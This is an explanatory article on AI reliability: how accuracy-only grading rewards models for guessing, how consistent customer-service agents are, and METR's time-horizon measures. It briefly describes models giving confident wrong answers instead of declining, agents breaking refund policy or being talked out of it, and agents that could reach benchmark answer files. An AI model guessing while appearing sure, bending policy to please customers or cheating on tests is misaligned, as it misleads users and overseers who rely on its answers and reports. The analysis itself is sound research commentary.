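Training after the text-prediction stage could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual grading discourages this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which such a reply might earn 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer containing factual errors earns 5 or 6.

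They propose a penalty, with the rule stated in the question itself. The examiner picks a threshold t and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. For a model whose chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Lose 1 point (t = 0.5) | Lose 3 points (t = 0.75) | Lose 9 points (t = 0.9) |
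|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer matters because how confident a model should be before answering depends on the harm an error could do. A wrong guess at an acronym does little harm, but a wrong figure for a lift's weight limit could be dangerous. If the question doesn't state the penalty, a model that often declines to answer will rank anywhere from best to worst depending on the examiner.

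The arithmetic is certain, but the claim that benchmark scoring makes models guess is less so. The paper contains no experiment that trains the same model under two grading schemes. It argues that developers choose their data, methods and final models partly by benchmark scores, and so end up favoring models that guess. It is also plausible that reinforcement learning encourages guessing more directly, since rewarding only correct final answers gives the model the same incentive during training.

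### Two models with similar knowledge

OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) has 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) used it to compare GPT-5 mini with the older o4-mini. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version in *Nature* of the paper behind the post, repeated the comparison and added a condition in which the question included an instruction to make a best guess.

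| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, 2025 figures | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini, 2025 figures | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, repeated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, repeated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would have ranked o4-mini first in both ordinary comparisons, although it gave about three times as many wrong answers. In the repeated test, a penalty of a tenth of a point per error would have reversed the order.

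The last two rows show that o4-mini had no advantage in knowledge, since GPT-5 mini got slightly more questions right when both models had to guess. One added instruction raised GPT-5 mini's error rate from 21% to 77%, so a model's error rate can change greatly while its knowledge stays the same.

### Current results

Both of those models are now old. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a newer test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Only three models scored above zero when the test came out in November 2025.

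The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right, so a model with a rate of 90% may still answer most questions correctly. Three models from the following months had almost the same accuracy but very different rates:

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
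|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54% | 91% | about 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | about 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | about 49% | 22% |

The accuracy figures come from Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, as does the net score of 33 from which the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro is derived. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported the rate for Gemini 3 Flash, and the rate for GPT-5.5 comes from a blog post, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026). The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that, in the test's first results, larger models tended to be more accurate but did not have lower hallucination rates.

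In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its test. On the revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a net score of 67. That implies about 12% wrong and 9% declined, so when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more often than it declines. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Gemini 3 Flash's rate was 91%, and although the questions have changed since then, that can hardly explain such a large drop within a year.

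Which of these models is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Fable 5.2 wins if each error loses one point. If each error lost nine points, the same answers would give it 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, which is worse than the zero a program would score by declining every question. A low hallucination rate is not enough to make a model good either, because that program's rate would also be zero. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

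### Whether models know what they know

A model can decline to answer at the right times only if it can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. This depends on calibration, which is whether its confidence matches how often it is right, and discrimination, which is whether its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

The SimpleQA figures allow a rough estimate of how well GPT-5 mini can tell which questions it will get wrong. When free to decline, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. When told to guess, it answered another 62% of the test but gained only 5.8 percentage points of right answers, so it was right on about 9% of the extra questions. It had evidently been declining the questions it was most likely to get wrong. But its threshold for answering was too low. With only 43% of its chosen answers right, it would have lost points overall under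 even a one-point penalty for each wrong answer.

Models use some of this knowledge only when prompted to. Kalai and colleagues also gave SimpleQA to four leading models of late 2025, with and without a stated penalty for errors. Telling the models that they would lose one point for each error raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained less. The instruction contained no facts about the questions, so the models must already have had some ability to tell which answers were doubtful.

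At penalties of three and nine points, the models either lacked enough of that ability or failed to use it, and all four scored below zero. They were told to answer only if they were more than 75% or 90% likely to be right, respectively, but their answers were right less often than that.

In another version of the experiment, each model answered twice and declined if its answers disagreed. This raised all four scores at every penalty. Answers that change between attempts, like the three birthdays for Kalai, suggest that the model is guessing, but this check can't detect a false answer that the model gives every time.

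Kalai and colleagues also reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities that the base model gave to its answers closely matched how often they were right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. The training seems to have damaged a signal of uncertainty that the base model already had, although giving well-calibrated probabilities to four options is easier than recognising that one has no answer.

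Research at Anthropic suggests one way the signal fails. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) explains that the model studied had a circuit for declining to answer, which was on by default and switched off when the model recognised a familiar name. The model could go wrong when it recognised a name but lacked the fact in question. Familiarity is usually a reasonable guide to knowledge, but a model that relies on it lacks part of the ability it needs. More knowledge could even make it harder to judge when to decline. OpenAI points out that a model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one with a little has to work out whether it has enough to answer.

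There is less evidence on whether training models to abstain carries over to new subjects. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 Anthropic paper, trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. The skill partly transferred to other kinds of task, but the predicted probabilities were less accurate there. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis found that 86 models had nearly the same net scores on public and private questions, so developers have not simply trained their models to decline the published ones. But the private questions cover the same subjects, so the result does not show what a model would do in a field unlike any it trained on.

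### The demand for an answer

Users may not want a model that often declines to answer. GPT-5 mini declined 62% of the questions it would otherwise have attempted, avoiding almost ten wrong answers for each right one it lost. That helps someone who will act on the answer without checking it, but the guesses may be worth having for someone who wants a lead to look up and can reject a bad one in seconds.

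Human ratings can lead a model to guess more or to hedge more. Naru News lists the preferences that developers use in training among the reasons models still guess. But InstructGPT, whose raters were told to reward humility, hedged on a question about a cannonball and a pumpkin. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in testing models with stated penalties, which is that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model that declines well when told the penalty for an error may still misjudge how much an error matters in an ordinary conversation.

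Leaderboards create a clearer conflict between reducing wrong answers and scoring well. In the 2026 experiment, when no penalty was stated, checking two answers against each other reduced wrong answers for all four models, but it also lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% and Grok 4's from 49% to 36%. A developer who cared most about accuracy would have left the check out, and accuracy has often been the headline figure. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, presented Gemini 3 Pro's progress on a version of SimpleQA as a rise from 54.5% to 72.1% correct.

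Developers have nonetheless reduced guessing. Besides the fall in Google's rates, OpenAI's own measure of hallucination fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra, The Next Web (2026) reported. Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview for honesty, which included not guessing when confidence is low, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the model's safety report. The model scored best of all the Claude models tested on nearly every measure of honesty.

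These improvements came while many prominent benchmarks still gave no credit for declining to answer, so such scoring discourages models from declining but doesn't prevent it. Some tests have also changed. In a benchmark of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs, a document now earns nothing if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

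## Customer-service agents that succeed once but not every time

A customer-service agent can mislead a customer, as a model that only answers questions can, but it can also send a refund to the wrong card or cancel the wrong flight. Companies want these agents to handle thousands of similar requests without supervision, and one successful demonstration is weak evidence that an agent will get the same request right every time.

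*τ-bench*, a simulation from the AI company Sierra, tests agents on this kind of work. Each task has four parts:

- **A customer.** A language model plays the customer, following a hidden instruction about who they are and what they want.
- **A database.** The retail version holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The airline version holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.
- **Tools.** The agent can see and change the database only through set functions, such as one that returns items from a delivered order.
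- **A written policy.** The tools enforce some of its rules, for instance by rejecting a payment card that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply the others itself, such as how many bags a customer may check for free.

The 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks each need few actions. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark of the same type, reports that an average task takes about three correct tool calls over a conversation of roughly 30 to 50 turns.

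### One request

In one retail task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle. She also wants to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her the most money, but she wants to know both amounts. To succeed, the agent has to do the following:

1. Identify her and find her order.
2. Notice that the policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't have both.
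3. Look up the prices and work out that the return would give her $54.04 and the exchange would save her $41.64.
4. Tell her both figures and get her agreement.
5. Return the bottle and refund her credit card.

A program then compares the database with the only correct outcome and searches the agent's messages for the two figures. The agent scores one if everything matches and zero otherwise. This grading is fast and objective but misses some faults. For example, an agent that returned the bottle without asking for her agreement would break the policy and still pass.

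An agent could fail this task because it can't keep track of the rules and prices, because it happens to make a mistake on one run, or because it attempts both changes to please the customer. Missing context is a less likely cause than in most real work, since the agent can get every fact it needs by reading the policy, searching the database or asking.

When the benchmark came out in 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt. Its chance of solving a retail task on all eight of eight attempts, called pass^8, was about 25%. That figure would have been 2% if GPT-4o had been equally likely to solve every task, and 61% if it had solved the same tasks every time. GPT-4o could therefore solve some tasks nearly every time, while its results on many others varied from run to run.

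### What the Princeton researchers did

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measured how reliability had changed over two years of new models. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the τ-bench simulation and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that people usually find easy but that may require browsing the web, reading files or running code. The oldest models were Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, from early 2024, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from spring 2026.

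The researchers ran each task five times. They also had GPT-4o rewrite each task's instructions in five ways, keeping the meaning but adding the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments typical of real users. In further runs, they injected tool and login errors with a probability of 20%, or changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. Afterwards, they asked each agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. A language model then checked the τ-bench conversations for broken rules.

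The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls random variation in the output, to zero, except for reasoning models, which don't offer this setting and ran with their defaults. Even at zero, runs still differed because servers don't carry out the calculations in exactly the same way each time. The researchers warn that agents may be less reliable in ordinary use, where developers often choose a higher temperature to get better results.

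### Four of the measures

The study has twelve measures, each running from 0 to 1. Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. Suppose an airline's agent receives the same valid refund request five times and approves it in three of them. Then p is 0.6, and the score is (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. If the request was invalid, p is 0.4 and the score is still 0.04.

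| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

An agent that always fails gets a perfect score, because the measure covers only whether the result is repeatable. Five runs are also too few to expose all inconsistency. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score zero, but it would average 0.20 because it sometimes gets four or five identical results by chance.

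Prompt robustness compares accuracy on the reworded instructions with accuracy on the originals:

prompt robustness = min(accuracy when reworded / original accuracy, 1)

An agent that falls from 80% to 68% scores 0.85.

The other two measures concern the agent's stated confidence. For calibration, the researchers sorted the answers into groups with similar confidence and calculated

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in group b − average confidence in group b|

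where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. An agent that is always 90% confident but succeeds 55% of the time scores 1 − 0.35 = 0.65.

For discrimination, they took every possible pair of one success and one failure:

discrimination = share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, an agent that gives 70% confidence to every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify the failures.

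### What they found

Scores from Princeton's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, show that accuracy rose much faster than reliability over 24 months. The table compares the least and most accurate of the 15 agents.

| Measure | Range across agents | Least accurate agent (17%) | Most accurate agent (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.69–0.87 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55–0.87 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
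| Prompt robustness | 0.76–0.96 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.36–0.93 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.54–0.75 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Tasks with no rule broken | 0.67–0.99 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends on how we measure it. The more accurate of these two agents scores 63 percentage points higher on accuracy but only 16 points higher on overall reliability. The lag is smaller if we compare how far each agent falls short of a perfect score. The more accurate agent's shortfall is smaller by about three-quarters in accuracy and half in reliability.

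Consistency remained low by the researchers' standards. An average score of 0.85 means that between 16% and 23% of tasks had mixed results in five runs, since each such task loses either 0.64 or 0.96 points. A company would consider that rate high if the tasks were refunds. Early reports of the study gave lower scores, from 30% to 75%, because the original formula gave zero to any task with mixed results. The researchers corrected the formula after outside readers spotted the mistake.

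Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. The study suggests that they vary more between runs because they can do a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but carry them out in a different order. The most accurate agent had the second-lowest score for keeping to the same order. Changes in order matter to an auditor who has to follow what the agent did, but much less to a customer who gets the right refund either way.

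Most agents were robust to technical faults such as a failed tool, but some lost up to a quarter of their accuracy when GPT-4o reworded the instructions to look as if a hurried person had typed them. If the rewording kept all the information, inconsistency explains this drop better than missing context does.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Given one success and one failure, the most accurate agent in the table was more confident about the success in only 54% of pairs. Its confidence roughly matched its accuracy on average but was almost useless for deciding which results to check.

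Rule violations became less common. The researchers checked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and cases where customers talked the agent out of following the policy. In every model, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Serious violations were rare, but the study leaves all violations out of its overall reliability score because an average could hide the serious ones.

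The gains also depended on the kind of work. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench's customer-service tasks but hardly at all on GAIA's open-ended questions, where Princeton researchers found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. One possible reason is that open-ended questions offer more ways to go wrong than customer service, which follows set procedures.

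### Faulty tasks

Errors in the benchmark caused some apparent failures. In 2025 Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. An agent that handled such a task correctly could still be marked as failing on every run, which would look the same as being unable to do the task.

The Princeton researchers used only the other 26 tasks for their main results, then compared them with results from all 50. Without the faulty tasks, accuracy rose considerably, and almost every agent looked safer and better at predicting its own success. An agent that is confident and right will seem overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and prompt robustness did not reliably improve, so bad answer keys can't explain most of the variation between runs. With only 26 tasks, each one is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy,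 so small differences between models on τ-bench mean little.

Agents could find GAIA's answers in a file that the researchers had left accessible and in copies of the benchmark online. The researchers blocked access to both before producing the final results.

### Whether capability will bring reliability

The study argues that reliability should be measured separately until agents are perfectly accurate, because accuracy alone won't show whether their failures are predictable. It accepts that an agent that always succeeds is also consistent, so perfect accuracy would make a separate measure unnecessary. But it calls this objection "practically vacuous", because agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

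This reply is weaker for consistency than for the other measures. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², however its failures are distributed across tasks. That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%, so an agent can't be highly accurate without also being fairly consistent. On the dashboard, the four most accurate agents also have the four highest outcome consistency scores. The prospect of harder benchmarks doesn't help the reply either, because the work at a refund desk doesn't get harder when researchers write a harder test. If the job stays the same, better models may simply bring the error rate low enough.

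The main disagreement is over how low the failure rate needs to be. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, argue that agents working alone where mistakes have serious consequences need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach this. They expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the last, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much work as going from 90% to 99%. They acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach full reliability in about three years, but they don't think progress will be linear.

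The discrimination scores support them better, since the most accurate agent had one of the two lowest. An agent that rarely fails may still be unable to tell when it has failed, and greater accuracy doesn't fix that until the failures have almost disappeared.

### What the study leaves open about causes

The study does not measure alignment. It excludes what it calls value alignment, along with deliberate attacks, and uses "safety" to mean only how much harm failures cause. It also notes that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share.

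The researchers attribute the wrong charges to the difficulty of exact numerical reasoning, which would make them a sign of a missing or unsteady ability. But an agent trained to satisfy people might also grant a refund that the policy forbids because the customer keeps asking. The language model that checked the conversations recorded both kinds of error as violations. Checking whom the errors favour would help separate these explanations. Arithmetic slips should favour the airline about as often as the customer, while an agent trying to please customers should err in their favour.

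### Simple questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether models can answer easy questions every time, without customers, tools or policies. The Google DeepMind benchmark has 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

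The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Given four tries, they had at least one success in every group of four question variants. But when a group counted only if the model got all four variants right across repeated attempts, the five averaged 86%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). Weaker models' scores fell much further, and the largest gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points.

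Part of the fall is arithmetic, because a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each of four answers right gets all four right 89% of the time. The questions also aren't a fair sample of easy ones, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong in four tries and if a failure would strike people as absurd. The 86% therefore doesn't measure how models do on everyday questions, but it does show that newer models haven't fully overcome their predecessors' weak points.

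The kind of mistake the best models made suggests that they lacked some of the necessary abilities, although their success in every group suggests that they had the abilities and used them inconsistently. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that images appear in 316 of the 544 questions, or 58%, so we would expect many visual errors anyway. Misjudging a position, direction or path made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects 23%.

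The stronger evidence for a missing ability is that extra reasoning helped models much less with images than with text and symbols. A model that slips on a text question can reread the words, try again and compare its answers, but if it has misperceived an image, further reasoning starts from the same wrong information.

An occasional success doesn't rule this out, because it may be a lucky guess. Someone who can tell only that there are four or five mugs will almost certainly guess the right number at least once in four tries.

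Other vision tests also found failures that persisted across repeated attempts. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed the same 461 of 2,876 items in each of three runs. That figure predates the addition of GPT-6 Astra's results. Counting was the weakest ability, with scores between 4.6% and 27.5%. The researchers argue that failures shared by models of such different designs are better evidence of a common limit than failures in one model. One of several examples in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) asks whether two more white books would fit on a shelf. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all wrongly answered on all three attempts that there was too little space. Elorian chose its examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is.

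Some visual failures come from inconsistency. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models 161 tasks on scientific images, with three attempts at each and tools for inspecting the images. Models solved similar numbers of tasks at least once, but the best were far more consistent. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, got 103 tasks right on all three attempts. Models also often failed after inspecting an image at length, so better access to the picture wasn't enough. Missing ability best explains most of the visual errors in Humanity's First Exam. But models have part of that ability, and a model near the limit of what it can see will look inconsistent.

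This matters for customer service mainly when the evidence is a picture, such as a photo of a damaged parcel. An agent that reads only text relies more on abilities that extra reasoning does improve.

### Assisting a person or working alone

How reliable an agent has to be depends on whether a person checks its work before it takes effect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* calls the arrangement augmentation if a person does and automation if no one does. Programmers have widely adopted coding assistants despite their mistakes, because they can reject a bad suggestion. When a chatbot is unsupervised, no one checks its answers before customers see them. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. When the airline refused to pay, a tribunal in British Columbia held it responsible for the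 chatbot's statement and awarded the customer damages.

A simple calculation shows when each arrangement makes sense. Let p be the agent's success rate, V the value of a success, L the cost of a failure that reaches the customer, C the cost of checking one result and d the share of failures that the checker catches. Staff handle the caught failures in the ordinary way, so these bring neither a gain nor a loss apart from the check. The average return per request is then

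agent alone: pV − (1 − p)L

agent with review: pV − C − (1 − p)(1 − d)L

Suppose each success saves the company $5 of staff time, each uncaught failure costs $60 in lost money and complaints, each check costs $1.50, and checkers catch 90% of failures.

| Success rate | Agent alone | Agent with review |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −$8.00 | $1.30 |
| 90% | −$1.50 | $2.40 |
| 95% | $1.75 | $2.95 |
| 99% | $4.35 | $3.39 |

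An agent with 80% accuracy, the level of the best agent in the Princeton study, makes a little money for the company as an assistant whose work is reviewed, but loses a lot if it works unsupervised. An unsupervised agent breaks even at an accuracy of L / (V + L), which is 92.3% here.

Review is worth its cost whenever C is less than (1 − p) × d × L, which with these figures means a success rate below about 97.2%. The benefit also depends on checkers paying attention. If they grew used to good work and caught only 40% of failures, an agent with a 95% success rate would return $1.45 with review and $1.75 without it.

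The cost of a failure matters most. If each failure cost $6,000, an unsupervised agent would need 99.92% accuracy to break even, which is within the range that Rabanser and colleagues give for high-stakes work. Ordinary review wouldn't be enough to make an agent with 99% accuracy break even. If a checker caught 90% of its failures, the agent would still lose an average of $2.55 per request, because one $6,000 failure would get through in every thousand requests.

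These formulas give two agents with the same accuracy the same average return, however consistent they are. Consistency raises the return when the company can use it to predict failures. If an agent with 90% accuracy always failed on the same recognisable tenth of requests, such as those with two payment cards, the company could send those requests to staff and let the agent handle the rest alone. It would then earn an average of $4.50 per request instead of losing $1.50.

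Good discrimination can bring some of the same benefit when the failures follow no obvious pattern. Suppose that the agent with 90% accuracy passes the 20 requests it is least confident about, out of every 100, to staff. The return depends on how many of its ten likely failures are among those 20:

| Failures passed to staff | Average return per request |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10 (no better than chance) | −$1.20 |
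| 5 of 10 | $0.75 |
| 8 of 10 | $2.70 |

An agent with a discrimination score of 0.75, the best among the 15, would have about five of its ten failures in that batch, if confidence for successes and failures follows two bell curves of equal width. That would turn a loss into a small profit, but the company would still earn more by having someone check every request. The most accurate agent in the study scored 0.54, so it would do little better than chance.

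## Long software tasks and the limits of automatic checking

The customer-service tasks in τ-bench take about three correct tool calls each. An agent has many more chances to go wrong in a software project that takes a person a day, and one unnoticed mistake can spoil all the later work that depends on it.

The best-known measurements of how AI agents handle long software tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do without human help. METR estimates a time horizon for each model, which is the task length at which it predicts the model will succeed at a chosen rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage and is a poor guide to how long the model works, because agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they get right.

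### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. **Time the people.** METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes after one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
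2. **Run the agent.** METR gives the model tools and a loop in which to act, adjusts this scaffold on a few practice tasks, and then makes six independent runs at each task in a larger set.
3. **Check the runs.** Programs grade the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, since these would inflate the horizon.
4. **Fit a curve.** METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones.

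The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length T as

P = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals h, P is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%. With h at four hours and β at 1, it is one hour.

Nearly all the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and the people who do them for comparison are also seeing them for the first time. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, who would be slower than someone familiar with the project. Agents have most of the context they would lack in ordinary jobs, so their failures in METR's suite are stronger evidence for the other explanations. The same design makes the horizon a poor guide to those jobs. METR found that agents did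 worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

### From minutes to a working week

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 4 minutes | 2–8 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
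| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | – |

The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which revised the estimates in January 2026 using 228 tasks. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she writes that in January she guessed the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. Seven weeks later, Opus 4.6 was already halfway to her central guess.

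By May the suite was too easy, and when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

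The growth rate is better established than the horizons. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that were eight hours or longer, and most of the human times in the November suite are also estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, turning 40 hours into 17 or 92.

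The same proportional increase in task length also adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. Difficulty hardly changed from two-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks. Progress from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

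### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for the fall in success on longer tasks in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. Its chance of finishing a task of length T is then

P = 2^(−T/h)

Half of its attempts survive a task of length h, a quarter survive 2h and an eighth survive 3h, just as radioactive atoms decay with a fixed half-life. To find the longest task that an agent can do at a given success rate, turn the formula round:

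T = h × log₂(1/P)

| Success rate required | If h is 16 hours | If h is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 12.9 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 6.1 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 3.5 minutes |

On this model, the same failure rate that lets an agent finish half of all two-day tasks can also make it too unreliable for a 15-minute job in which at most one failure in 100 is acceptable.

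Ord's model also gives a rough idea of how soon AI models might become reliable. For short tasks, making h ten times longer makes failures about ten times rarer. That takes 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the current rate. Rabanser and colleagues expected each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the last. The same is true under Ord's model, but each cut would take only about a year for as long as the trend lasted.

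Measured success rates don't fall exactly as a constant failure rate predicts, though. When Ord wrote, METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes, fairly close to the 19 minutes his model predicts. Claude Opus 4.5 fits much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes.

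The gap grows at higher success rates. Extending METR's logistic curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, while Ord's formula gives four minutes. Neither figure is very reliable. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, nearly all very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### Failing the same tasks every time

Looking at repeated runs of the same task is a stronger test. METR did this for GPT-5, whose time horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, using tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

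If task length alone determined GPT-5's chance of success, that chance would have been between 40% and 63% on each of these tasks, and six runs would have given mixed results on more than nine tasks in ten. METR found mixed results on about three in ten, so success depended mostly on which task GPT-5 was attempting.

This doesn't refute Ord's formula, but it changes what we can infer from it. Ord suggested that longer tasks involve more subtasks and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. The agent may fail a subtask because it slipped or because it can't do that subtask at all. Suppose each extra hour of work has a fixed chance of including a step the agent can't do. Success would fall with task length along the same curve as if the agent had slipped at random, but any task that included such a step would fail on every run.

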